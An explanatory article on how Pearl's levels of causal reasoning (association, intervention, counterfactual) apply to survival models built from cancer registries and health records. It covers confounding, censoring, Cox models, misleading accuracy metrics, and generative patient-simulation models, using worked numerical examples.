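# Pearl's causal framework and survival predictions from health records

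## Pearl's three levels of causal question, and what survival data record

A survival model estimates how long a person is likely to live after some starting point, usually a diagnosis, using the records of people who reached that point earlier. Many survival models are fitted to data from a registry, a database of diagnoses, treatments and deaths for a whole population or group of hospitals. The people who run a registry do not assign the treatments it records. Other models are fitted to electronic health records, the continually updated files hospitals keep on their patients. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a framework for reasoning about cause and effect that helps to separate the questions that can be answered with such a model from those that need more than records.

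A woman with an early lung tumour can have either surgery or radiotherapy. Her doctor enters her age, the tumour's stage and each treatment in turn into a model trained on a registry. The model predicts a 70% chance of being alive in five years with surgery and a 45% chance with radiotherapy (the figures are invented). Both predictions may be accurate for past patients of her age and stage who had those treatments. But she wants to know her own chance of living five years if she has surgery, and her chance if she has radiotherapy instead. Surgeons tend to operate on people fit enough to get through an operation, so some of the 25-point gap may come from differences in patients' fitness rather than from the treatments.

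Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what we observe, such as how survival differs between patients who had surgery and patients who had radiotherapy. Intervention covers what would happen if someone acted, such as how many patients would live if all of them had surgery. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened had someone acted otherwise. For example, the family of a man who had radiotherapy and died in the second year may wonder whether he would have lived with surgery. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches the levels to seeing, doing and imagining, and places supervised learning, the method behind most survival models, at the level of association.

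### Equations, graphs and do(x)

The framework is based on the structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved background factors. The background factors have a probability distribution and are the model's only source of randomness. Once their values are fixed for one patient, the equations determine all her other variables in the model.

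Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population of patients, a drug, and a disease that kills many of them. A quarter of the patients have an unobserved natural resistance to the disease. Three equations define the rest of the example.

- Hypertension appears in 95% of resistant patients and in nobody else.
- Doctors use the drug to counter hypertension. They prescribe it to 90% of patients who have hypertension and to 10% of patients who do not.
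- A patient who takes the drug lives if she is resistant and dies if she is not. Without the drug, a resistant patient has a 70% chance of living and anyone else has a 30% chance.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In this example, one arrow runs from hypertension to the drug and another from the drug to survival. Resistance influences both hypertension and survival but appears in no record, so by Pearl's convention a dashed, double-headed arrow joins those two to represent a hidden common cause. The graph shows which variables affect which, but not the percentages. Most of its content is in the missing arrows. For instance, omitting an arrow from hypertension to survival means assuming that raising or lowering a patient's blood pressure would change her survival only by changing whether she gets the drug.

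The notation do(x) means setting a variable to x by action, as opposed to observing that it equals x. Finding out what happens when everybody takes the drug means replacing the equation for prescribing with "drug = yes" and leaving the other equations and the distribution of background factors unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrow that points into the drug. The quantity of interest is then P(lives | do(drug)), the share of survivors if everyone took the drug, instead of P(lives | drug), the share of survivors among people who happened to take it.

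Replacing the equation for treatment assumes that all the other equations stay as they were, an assumption that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, list as autonomy. It would fail if treating everybody filled the clinics and left nurses less time for each patient, because the survival equation would then change too. A randomized trial physically makes the same replacement. The investigators assign treatment by a coin toss instead of the doctors' habits, and the coin toss is unrelated to anything else about the patient.

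### The drug example worked through

Suppose 10,000 of these patients pass through ordinary care, and someone who could see resistance sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Patients | Alive | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug, resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 0 |
| Took the drug, not resistant | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| No drug, resistant | 350 | 245 | 105 |
| No drug, not resistant | 6,750 | 2,025 | 4,725 |

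A registry would hold only the totals for the drug. Of the 2,900 patients who took it, 2,150 (74%) lived. Of the 7,100 who did not, 2,270 (32%) lived. Any good survival model would learn this 42-point difference, and its predictions would remain accurate for new patients from the same clinics.

Under do(drug), everyone takes the drug. The resistant quarter lives and the rest die, so survival is 25%. Under do(no drug), 70% of the resistant quarter and 30% of the others live, so survival is 40%. Giving the drug to everyone would cause 15 more deaths per hundred people than giving it to no one, even though in the records its users survive at more than twice the rate of non-users.

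Resistance causes the reversal. About 74% of the people who took the drug were resistant, against 5% of the people who did not, because resistance brings on hypertension and hypertension prompts the prescription. Resistance also keeps people alive with or without treatment. It is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes them associated without one causing the other. (Hypertension does appear in the records, and because resistance sways the doctors only through it, adjusting for it would recover the right answer in this case.)

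The table also shows, unlike the comparison of averages, that ordinary care saves 44% of these patients, more than either blanket policy. The drug raises a resistant patient's chance of survival from 70% to 100% and lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Doctors who prescribe by blood pressure mostly give it to the patients it helps, which makes their records a misleading guide to the drug's effect.

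The remaining question is the counterfactual one of how many patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. We first use what happened to infer the patients' background factors, and find that 105 of the 4,830 who died untreated were resistant. We then replace the prescribing equation with "drug = yes" and solve again for the same people. Only the resistant patients live, so about 2% (105 of 4,830) would have survived with the drug. The same procedure shows that about 90% of the untreated patients who lived would have died on the drug.

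No experiment on this population could measure the 2%. A trial would measure the 25% and the 40%, because each arm carries out one of the two interventions, but the 2% refers to people who have already died without treatment. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes the general point that nobody can re-run a trial on the same subjects to see what would have happened to them without the drug they took. The 2% is available here only because Bareinboim and colleagues wrote the equations themselves.

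Wang and colleagues borrow a non-medical example to show how an intervention differs from a counterfactual. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads rather than tails has no effect on your chance of winning, because both calls win half the time. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have been $10,000 richer if you had called tails.

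The woman with the lung tumour is asking a question at the level of intervention. She has not yet been treated, and she wants to know the chance of survival under do(surgery) and under do(radiotherapy) for people who share her characteristics. Bareinboim and colleagues write this generally as P(y | do(x), c), where c stands for what the doctor knows about the patient. The registry model gave her P(y | x, c), which lacks the do-operator.

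### What data at one level leave open

The levels are nested. The answers to all counterfactual questions determine the answers to all questions about interventions, and observation is the special case of intervening on nothing, as Ibeling and Icard set out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). A registry user needs to reason in the opposite direction, from lower levels to higher ones. But by the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost any structural causal model there is another that agrees with it on every question at one level and disagrees on some question at the level above.

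"Almost any" means that if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a lower level determines a higher one is zero. From association to intervention there are no exceptions: for every true model, another model fits the observational data perfectly but gives a different answer about what treatment does.

Bareinboim and colleagues construct three such models. In each, half the patients get a treatment, half of all patients recover, and treated and untreated patients recover equally often.

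In the simplest, one coin decides who gets the treatment and a separate coin decides who recovers. The treatment does nothing.

In another world, half the patients recover whether or not they are treated. A quarter would recover if treated but never get the treatment. The last quarter get it and die anyway. Observational records from this world look exactly like records from the world where the treatment is useless, yet treating everybody would raise recovery from a half to three quarters.

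In the last model, the treatment cures half the patients, who would otherwise have died, and kills the other half, who would otherwise have lived. A trial would show 50% recovery in both arms, and so no average effect, just as in the coin-toss model. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the coin-toss model, whereas in this one he would have lived without it. No trial of the treatment, however large, can distinguish the two models.

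The theorem holds at any sample size because it assumes the probabilities are known exactly, as they would be from an infinite sample. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing information. In one family of models built for the purpose, the information needed to answer questions about interventions, beyond complete knowledge of the observational data, grows with the square of the number of variables. In the drug example, a registry ten times larger would narrow the error bars around 74% and 32% but would not help determine the 25% and 40%.

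The theorem applies only to what can be inferred from data alone. An analyst can add causal assumptions from elsewhere, and nearly all causal inference consists of doing so. The assumptions often take the form of a graph. If the graph is right and no two variables share a hidden cause, every interventional probability can be computed from observational data by a fixed formula. If there are hidden common causes, such a formula may or may not exist. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that have the same graph and produce identical records, yet treating everybody leads to a good outcome for 1 in 8 people in one model and 5 in 8 in the other. Showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions is called identification. The field sums up the need for causal assumptions in the adage "no causes-in, no causes-out", which Bareinboim and colleagues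 trace to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

Scholars disagree about whether there are really three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues name the philosopher Tim Maudlin as a sceptic about intervention and the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about counterfactuals. The label doesn't quite fit Maudlin. In a 2019 Boston Review piece on *The Book of Why*, Pearl's popular book with Dana Mackenzie, he accepted that interventions make sense but denied that they form a separate level. His example is a person who wants to swat a fly while holding a fragile lamp over a stone floor. She holds on because she sees that letting go would break the lamp, and by the same reasoning she accepts the counterfactual that the lamp would have shattered had she let go.

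Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), on his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He agreed that an intervention can be phrased as a counterfactual, but said this is unnecessary for population averages, since erasing arrows on a graph is enough. Some counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused one particular man's death, cannot be translated into do(x). The example of the curing-and-killing treatment seems to settle this point in Pearl's favour, because two models can agree about every intervention and still give opposite answers about whether the treatment killed the man who died. Dawid would reply that nobody should want such an answer. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objected that nobody can ever observe counterfactual outcomes or test the assumptions made about them. His objection does not affect the distinction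 between association and intervention, which is the one that matters for the woman's choice of treatment.

### Event times, censoring and the survival curve

The drug example records survival as a yes or a no. Real records hold dates, and the dates are often incomplete.

Survival prediction is older than statistics. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) begins its history with John Graunt's table of London deaths, published in 1662. Graunt had causes of death but no ages, so he largely guessed the ages from the causes. A few decades later, Edmond Halley calculated yearly chances of dying from the records of what is now Wrocław and used them to price annuities.

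In modern survival data, each patient has an event time E, measured from diagnosis to death or whatever event is under study. For many patients E is unknown because the study closed while they were alive or because they moved away. These patients are censored, meaning that their follow-up ended before the event was seen. Each patient also has a censoring time C, and the record keeps the smaller of E and C, along with a marker for which one it was. Censoring can affect most of a dataset. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 23-year prostate cancer study in which roughly 68 to 80% of the men did not die of prostate cancer and so count as censored for that event.

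How an analyst handles patients whose deaths were not observed can greatly change a survival estimate. Suppose five people enter a study. One dies at one year, one leaves at two years, one dies at three, one dies at four, and one is alive when the study closes at five. If the analyst discards the one who left and the one still alive, the other three are all dead by year four, so estimated five-year survival is zero even though one participant was alive at five years. Chen's further reason against discarding is that people who have yet to experience an event may have characteristics that make it less likely, and a model trained without them cannot learn this. Recording only whether each patient was alive on a fixed date doesn't solve the problem because, as *CleanSurvival* notes, it discards the timing of events.

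Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. It estimates the chance of surviving past each time at which someone died, counting only the people still under observation, and multiplies these chances together.

1. At year one, five people are at risk and one dies. Four fifths get through, and the estimate drops to 0.80.
2. At year two one person leaves. The estimate does not move, but only three people remain at risk.
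3. At year three, one of the three dies. The estimate becomes 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53.
4. At year four, one of the remaining two dies, and the estimate falls to 0.27, where it stays until year five.

These numbers, plotted against time, form a survival curve, which shows the probability S(t) of living beyond each time t. The area under the curve up to a chosen horizon is the restricted mean survival time, the average time lived up to that horizon. For the five patients, it is 3.4 years out of a possible five.

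The method is designed to count the person who left at year two in its first step, but it assumes that after leaving she faces the same risks as the people who stayed. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three situations. Censoring is random when it has nothing to do with survival, as when patients move house for reasons unrelated to health. It is independent given the recorded characteristics when, for example, patients with high-grade tumours drop out more often and die sooner, but within each grade the people who drop out resemble those who stay. It is dependent when some unrecorded factor affects both dropout and survival, and then the usual estimates go wrong. In general, an analyst cannot tell from the data which of these holds. As with resistance in the drug example, the analyst has to assume something about people whose outcomes nobody saw.

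### Hazards, the Cox model and the concordance index

Survival modellers mostly work with the hazard, the rate of the event among those still at risk. If 1,000 patients are alive at the start of a month and 20 die during it, the hazard at that time is about 2% a month. A high early hazard makes the survival curve drop steeply at the start, and a hazard of zero makes it flat. The survival curve can be calculated from the hazard over time, and vice versa.

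In 1972 the statistician David Cox proposed the model that medical research still uses most. It writes the hazard of a patient with characteristics x as

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β·x)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard shared by everyone and the exponential is a multiplier that depends on the patient. The baseline may take any shape over time, which spares the analyst from having to guess one. The price is an assumption that the ratio of hazards between any two patients stays the same throughout follow-up. As *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out, the ratio may well change as time passes, and some recent machine-learning models drop the assumption while others keep it.

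The ratio of that rate between two groups is the hazard ratio, and medical papers report it constantly. A hazard ratio of 0.7 for surgery against radiotherapy means that at every moment surgical patients still alive die at 70% of the rate of radiotherapy patients still alive. If half the radiotherapy group survives five years, the Cox model then puts five-year survival after surgery at 0.5 to the power 0.7, or 62%. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a ratio that the operation produced from one that the selection of fitter patients produced. (As a measure of a treatment's effect the hazard ratio has further troubles, some of which persist even in a trial.)

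Many newer models replace the sum β·x with a neural network or drop Cox's form entirely. Chen cites an online catalogue of more than 60 survival models based on deep learning, and notes that it is incomplete. Researchers mostly compare these models by the concordance index. Among all pairs of patients for which the records show who died first, the index is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lillelund and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which more than 80% of survival studies used the concordance index as their main measure.

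The index measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that predicted every death at twice its true time would still get a perfect score, since doubling leaves the ranking intact. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit the papers' aims. Often the aim was to predict times or probabilities accurately, but the measure assessed only ranking.

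Their complaint concerns prediction, and a model that fully answered it could still mislead about treatment. In the drug example, a predictor that used only whether the patient took the drug would score about 0.68 at telling patients who live from patients who die, with ties counted as half. It would rank drug-takers, who do survive more often, as the safer group, but giving the drug to everyone on that basis would lower survival from 44% to 25%. Better measures of prediction, such as checks that a predicted 70% comes true 70% of the time, would not expose the error either, because 74% and 32% are both correct predictions for patients whom the same doctors go on treating in the same way.

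### What registries contain

The largest collections of cancer survival data come from registries. The best known in the United States is SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), which the National Cancer Institute has funded since 1973. The institute's fact sheet, *SEER Overview*, lists what the registries routinely collect: the patient's demographics, the primary tumour's site, cell type and stage at diagnosis, the first course of treatment, and follow-up on whether the patient is still alive. SEER collects every reported cancer case from 22 geographic areas. *SEER Overview* puts coverage at 45.9% of the US population, while the institute gives about 48% elsewhere.

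SEER collects cases by geographic area, so it includes patients whom no trial would have enrolled, such as the very old and people treated far from any research centre. The National Cancer Database (NCDB), which the American College of Surgeons runs with the American Cancer Society, gathers its cases from accredited hospitals. It also records diagnosis, stage, treatment and survival, but only for patients who reached one of those hospitals. According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Surveillance Programs and Registries in the United States*, no single programme covers the whole country.

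Treatment is the least detailed part of the SEER record. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER-CAHPS* describes the treatment information as cancer-directed surgery and radiotherapy given in the first course, so an operation for a relapse two years later is not included. For the woman choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, the file would contain thousands of patients of her age and tumour stage who had one or the other, and how long each of them lived. The standard items don't record how well a patient could climb a flight of stairs or why the surgeon decided to operate.

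## What a survival model trained on past patients predicts

For the woman with the lung tumour, the registry model predicted five-year survival of 70% with surgery and 45% with radiotherapy. Many survival models would give her a single figure based on her age and the tumour's stage. They return S(t | c), the chance of living past time t among people with those characteristics, whatever treatment they had. If 80% of past patients like her had surgery and the rest had radiotherapy, their five-year survival is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45%, or 65%.

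The 65% depends on how surgeons chose their patients. If they began to operate on only half of such patients, the 65% would no longer hold. Redoing the sum with 50% as the share who have surgery would not give the new figure, because the patients who no longer had surgery would probably be the frailest of those who used to have it, so the 70% and the 45% would change too.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call such a figure a risk "under current care". A prediction under current care is the expected outcome if doctors go on choosing treatment as they did in the training data. It takes in everything that happened to those patients later, including second operations and drugs for a relapse. The care is also never quite current, because a five-year prediction needs patients whom the registry has followed for five years.

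A survival model trained on past patients predicts what an observer would see if nobody changed anything, which places its predictions at the first level of Pearl's framework. Choosing a treatment requires a prediction under intervention, which is the expected outcome for a patient with given characteristics if a particular treatment were given or withheld. Modellers commonly include treatment as an input, keep only one treatment group, or ignore treatment. Users have mistaken the results of all three approaches for predictions under intervention.

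### Treatment as an input

The PREDICT model estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues applied it to a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and has a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 3.5. Her predicted risk was 15% with the drugs, and 11% when they changed only that input to "no drugs". The 2024 preprint of *The risks of risk assessment* gives a risk of 11% on the drugs and 8% off them for a woman with a cholesterol ratio of 1.1.

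These predictions don't imply that the woman should stop taking her tablets. People take these drugs because they have had high blood pressure, and PREDICT has no input for an earlier diagnosis of it. A woman with a reading of 120 on the drugs would often have a higher one without them, while a woman with the same reading off the drugs has normal blood pressure without treatment. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Both figures may be accurate, but they describe different groups of women.

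A different problem arises when a model's inputs include something that the treatment or habit itself causes. A model of COVID-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, showed a lower hazard of death for smokers than for non-smokers. Its inputs included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same lung disease leaves out whatever harm smoking does by causing lung disease. The modellers warned against interpreting the result causally, but French policymakers nearly excluded smokers from measures to protect people at high risk.

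Switching the treatment input from yes to no gives two predictions under intervention only if the other inputs account for the confounders, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the way patients entered the data did not create an additional association between treatment and survival. Modellers usually choose inputs for accuracy, and inputs that make a model very accurate can fail all three conditions.

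### Keeping only one treatment group

Some modellers train only on patients who had the treatment, hoping to learn what it would do for a new patient. This is standard practice for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A systematic review found 58 studies that predicted outcomes for ECMO patients, and all of them used only patients already on the machine. Yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to connect to it.

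Doctors had already picked the patients in those studies, so a model trained on them predicts survival for the kind of patient doctors would have connected anyway. It may be badly wrong about the patients they turned down, who can differ in ways that were not recorded.

Even if the model correctly predicted every patient's chance of surviving on the machine, the decision to connect them would also depend on their chance without it. A 40% chance of surviving on the machine is a strong reason to connect a patient who would otherwise have a 5% chance, but a weak one if they would otherwise have a 38% chance. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, also lacks this comparison. Its developers used only patients who had the surgery, and others then suggested using it to decide whether to operate.

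Training only on untreated patients doesn't help either. If the PREDICT team had dropped everybody on blood pressure drugs, the model would again have put the 75-year-old woman's risk at about 11%. That figure probably comes from fairly healthy people who never needed the drugs, and stopping hers would not make her like them.

### Leaving treatment out

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to find pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was so low that they could safely stay at home. They trained an algorithm on data from patients treated in hospital, and it predicted a low risk for those with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The likely explanation is that hospitals gave these patients intensive care, which lowered their risk. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would take away that care.

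QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers excluded people already taking statins but did not account for those who started later. In an invented example, a group has a 12% risk without statins, half its members soon start taking statins, and the drugs cut their risk by a quarter. Then 10.5% of the group will have a heart attack or stroke, and a model trained on their records would predict that figure. A doctor who reads it as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk.

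*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four questions that a model might be used to answer about a treatment some patients start during follow-up.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| How likely is the event, whatever treatment the patient starts? | Heart attack or stroke in QRISK3 |
| How likely is it that the patient has the event or starts the treatment? | Heart attack, cardiovascular death or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart |
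| How likely is the event before treatment starts? | Death on the waiting list for a liver transplant |
| How likely is the event if the patient never starts the treatment? | Natural pregnancy without IVF |

Only an answer to the last question can inform a decision to start the treatment. The other answers all assume that doctors will go on starting it as often, and in the same kinds of patient, as before. The last is also the hardest to estimate, because it concerns what would have happened to treated people had they gone untreated. (One approach counts some untreated patients more heavily to stand in for them.)

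An analyst can answer the wrong question by accident. For example, if an analyst censors patients on a liver waiting list when they get a transplant, the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that they would have died at the same rate as those still waiting. The result overestimates how many people actually die on the list.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

A survival model predicts outcomes under current care, but that care changes once doctors act on the predictions. The change can harm patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved that one of the most common checks on a model's predictions can miss this harm.

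Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiation. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones, and has always given them all radiotherapy. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% of whom live at least six months with or without it. It raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% among patients with fast-growing tumours.

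A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 60% and 40% survival. The hospital wants to spare dying patients the side effects, so it decides to give radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| Policy | Slow tumours, alive at six months | Fast tumours, alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everybody | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
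| Radiotherapy if predicted survival is above 50% | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 100 more patients die within six months. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the counterpart of the concordance index for yes-or-no outcomes. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast ones. Both shares were 60% before the change, and afterwards they are 75% and 67%. The AUC therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better even though its use has led to more deaths.

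In general, if a hospital used to treat everybody or nobody and now treats only the group with the better predicted survival, the model's AUC cannot fall as long as the treatment doesn't lower survival in either group. A model that was highly accurate in the original data can still cause harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose at ordinary sizes of treatment effect, including cases where the effect hardly differed between the groups.

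The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose the hospital used to give nobody radiotherapy, so the model learned survival rates of 60% for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones. Doctors now give radiotherapy to the patients with fast tumours because their prediction is worse. Their survival rises to 40% and 100 more people live, but the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the harmful one.

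Calibration, the match between predicted chances and observed frequencies, does better here. In the harmful case, the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours, but only 20% of those patients live. The helpful model is also off by 20 points, in the other direction. In this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has achieved nothing, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients whose survival doesn't depend on it. Fewer survivors than predicted is a warning, although other changes in the hospital could also cause this. The usual remedy for poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. Here, the retrained model would predict 20% for fast tumours, which would make leaving those patients untreated seem even more reasonable.

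The proofs assume two groups of patients and a single treatment policy for everyone before the model is used, whereas registries include both treated and untreated patients. The radiotherapy hospital is also hypothetical, so the result shows that such harm can go unnoticed, but not how often it happens. The reasoning that leads to it is fairly common, however. Doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid giving heavy treatment to patients expected to do badly.

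Official checklists do not guard against the problem. According to *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024), a model like the radiotherapy one could meet every requirement that the American Joint Committee on Cancer sets for endorsing a prediction model, and neither larger datasets nor more flexible algorithms would help. The historical records do not include the model's output, so they cannot directly show what happens when doctors begin to follow it.

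### Larger models and simulated patients

Researchers have since trained much larger models that simulate a patient's whole future instead of predicting a single risk. The best known is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They built it by adapting the design behind chatbots. The model takes a person's diagnoses in order, with the age at each, and calculates a hazard, or daily rate, for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. A computer uses these hazards to randomly draw the next event and its date, adds the event to the history, and repeats until the simulated life is complete.

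Delphi-2M was trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Its average AUC was about 0.76 for a person's next diagnosis and about 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Its AUC was 0.67 on 1.9 million Danes without retraining. Simulations that started at age 60 closely matched how common each disease was among people aged 70 to 75, but they were much less reliable for individuals. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, and under 14% were correct after 20 years, compared with 12 to 13% for guesses from age and sex alone.

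Some of what Delphi-2M learned reflects how the data were collected. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who have any other hospital record. This helps prediction, partly because the Biobank lacks hospital data for some participants, but having a hospital record does not cause septicaemia. The model has no inputs for drugs or operations, so a user cannot ask about their effects. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the links it finds as causes that someone could use to change a patient's future.

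Newer models let users change values in a patient's record. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained one on more than 300,000 patients of the University of Tokyo Hospital. They took 195 admissions for COVID-19, changed one recorded value at a time and simulated the next week 256 times for each. When they raised C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, more simulated patients died. When they raised creatinine, which builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail, more died and fewer got the antiviral drug remdesivir, consistent with guidelines at the time.

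When a patient's record is edited to show a higher value for a marker, the model bases its prediction on other people who had higher values. Those people were sicker in many ways, and injecting the marker into the patient would not necessarily make him as sick as they were, so these simulations are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They did show that the model had learned real patterns of illness and prescribing. The researchers did not simulate alternative treatments, which they say would need "robust causal simulation modeling".

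In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) simulated treatments with HealthFormer, a model trained on 667 kinds of measurement from more than 15,000 people. They built artificial populations resembling those of published trials, added a drug or an exercise habit to each record, and compared the predicted changes with the trials' results. The predicted direction was right in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted size fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30 of them.

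This is the best evidence so far that simulated interventions can resemble real ones, but the errors are large. The model predicted that rosuvastatin would cut LDL cholesterol by 25%, but the trial found a 46% cut. For ramipril it predicted a 10% fall in blood pressure, against 2.4% in the trial. The model also overestimated the side benefits of several diabetes drugs, perhaps because, as the team suggests, improvements in observational data can seem to come from a drug when they have other causes. Getting the direction right is also a weak test when the trials are of treatments that work, since a model that predicted a benefit from every treatment would pass it. The outcomes were measurements such as cholesterol, not survival. Lutsker and colleagues write that they do not present HealthFormer as "a counterfactual or causal engine".

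Training on more patients cannot by itself raise a model to the level of intervention, because the causal hierarchy theorem holds even with unlimited data. This applies even to CoMET, which was trained on 118 million patients from 310 American health systems. More detail about each patient might help, however. *TWICE* (2026), which presents a model of intensive care patients, points out that writing a treatment into a record and simulating forward is a form of g-computation. This established method correctly predicts the outcome of an intervention if, among other conditions, the records contain the confounders. If they don't, the simulation can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling, so a model may predict that a vasopressor will lower it.

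Realistic output can hide such errors. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that generative models make it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are not clinically valid. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, a review by Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), separates three tasks: forecasting a patient's course under observed care, estimating it under a different treatment, and evaluating a treatment policy. Accurate forecasts under observed care are not evidence that a model can do the other two tasks.

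### Where a prognosis is enough

Much of what people want from a survival model doesn't involve choosing a treatment. If the woman with the lung tumour has the operation, the 70% becomes the right figure for her, provided that surgeons still choose patients as they used to, because it describes people of her age and stage whom surgeons also judged fit for an operation. She can use it to decide when to retire, and her doctors can use it to plan her follow-up. The 2024 preprint suggests keeping ordinary prediction models for such purposes, including care planning and psychological support.

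Health services can also plan using predictions of what will happen under current care, as long as care changes slowly. Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding up individual forecasts to estimate how much illness a region will face over the next decade or two. Moritz Gerstung, one of Delphi-2M's creators, hopes such models will "anticipate healthcare needs at scale", according to *What comes next for your health and when* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

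A single risk can sometimes settle a treatment decision. A patient who would very probably do well untreated has little to gain from treatment, however effective it is, and one who would do badly even with treatment may reasonably decline it. The first decision requires the patient's risk without treatment, and the second requires her risk with it. A prediction under current care is neither of these unless the patients in the data all went without the treatment, or all had it, regardless of their condition.

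When trials have already measured a treatment's effect, a patient's expected benefit depends mostly on her risk without treatment. Suppose trials show that a drug given after breast cancer surgery cuts the risk of recurrence by a third. The drug would lower a woman's risk by ten percentage points if it was 30% without the drug, and by one point if it was 3%. Some prediction tools use trial effects in this way. The calculation assumes that the drug cuts the risk by the same proportion in both women. That assumption fails for radiotherapy in the example above, because it helps only the patients with fast-growing tumours.

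## How a registry can make a treatment look better or worse than it is

When no trial has measured a treatment's effect, the obvious substitute is to compare the people in a registry who had the treatment with those who did not. Hormone therapy for prostate cancer cuts off the testosterone that most prostate tumours need to grow. It is a useful test of this approach because we already know from trials that it lowers the risk of dying from the cancer.

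In *Limits of observational data in determining outcomes from cancer therapy*, Giordano and colleagues (2008) studied 5,245 men with locally advanced prostate cancer, using SEER records linked to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people over 65. Men who had hormone therapy died of prostate cancer at 1.5 times the rate of men who did not (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.92). Adjusting for other illnesses, the extent of the cancer and other characteristics barely changed this. The paper's analyses of active treatment versus observation for lower-risk prostate cancer and of chemotherapy for colon cancer also gave improbable results.

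### Sicker patients and fitter patients

Adjustment cannot help much when the registry lacks the information that led doctors to treat. In an invented example, 1,000 men have records showing the same stage of cancer. Half have aggressive tumours, which their doctors recognise from test results that never reach the registry. The doctors give hormone therapy to 400 of these 500 men and to 100 of the other 500. It lowers every man's risk of dying of the cancer by a quarter, from 40% to 30% if his tumour is aggressive and from 8% to 6% if it isn't. Yet the registry shows 126 deaths from the cancer among the 500 treated men and only 72 among the 500 untreated.

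This is confounding by indication, as with the blood pressure tablets. On the causal graph, one arrow runs from tumour aggressiveness to hormone therapy and another to death. Adjusting for stage does not remove the confounding, because every man has the same stage.

A patient's fitness also has arrows to treatment and death, but it makes an operation more likely and death less likely, so it makes surgery look better than it is. *EQUIPOISE*, a 2026 registry study, compared surgery for prostate cancer with radiotherapy plus hormone therapy. Before any adjustment, surgical patients had lower overall mortality but were no less likely to die of prostate cancer. *EQUIPOISE* explains that the men who had radiotherapy were older and had more other illnesses.

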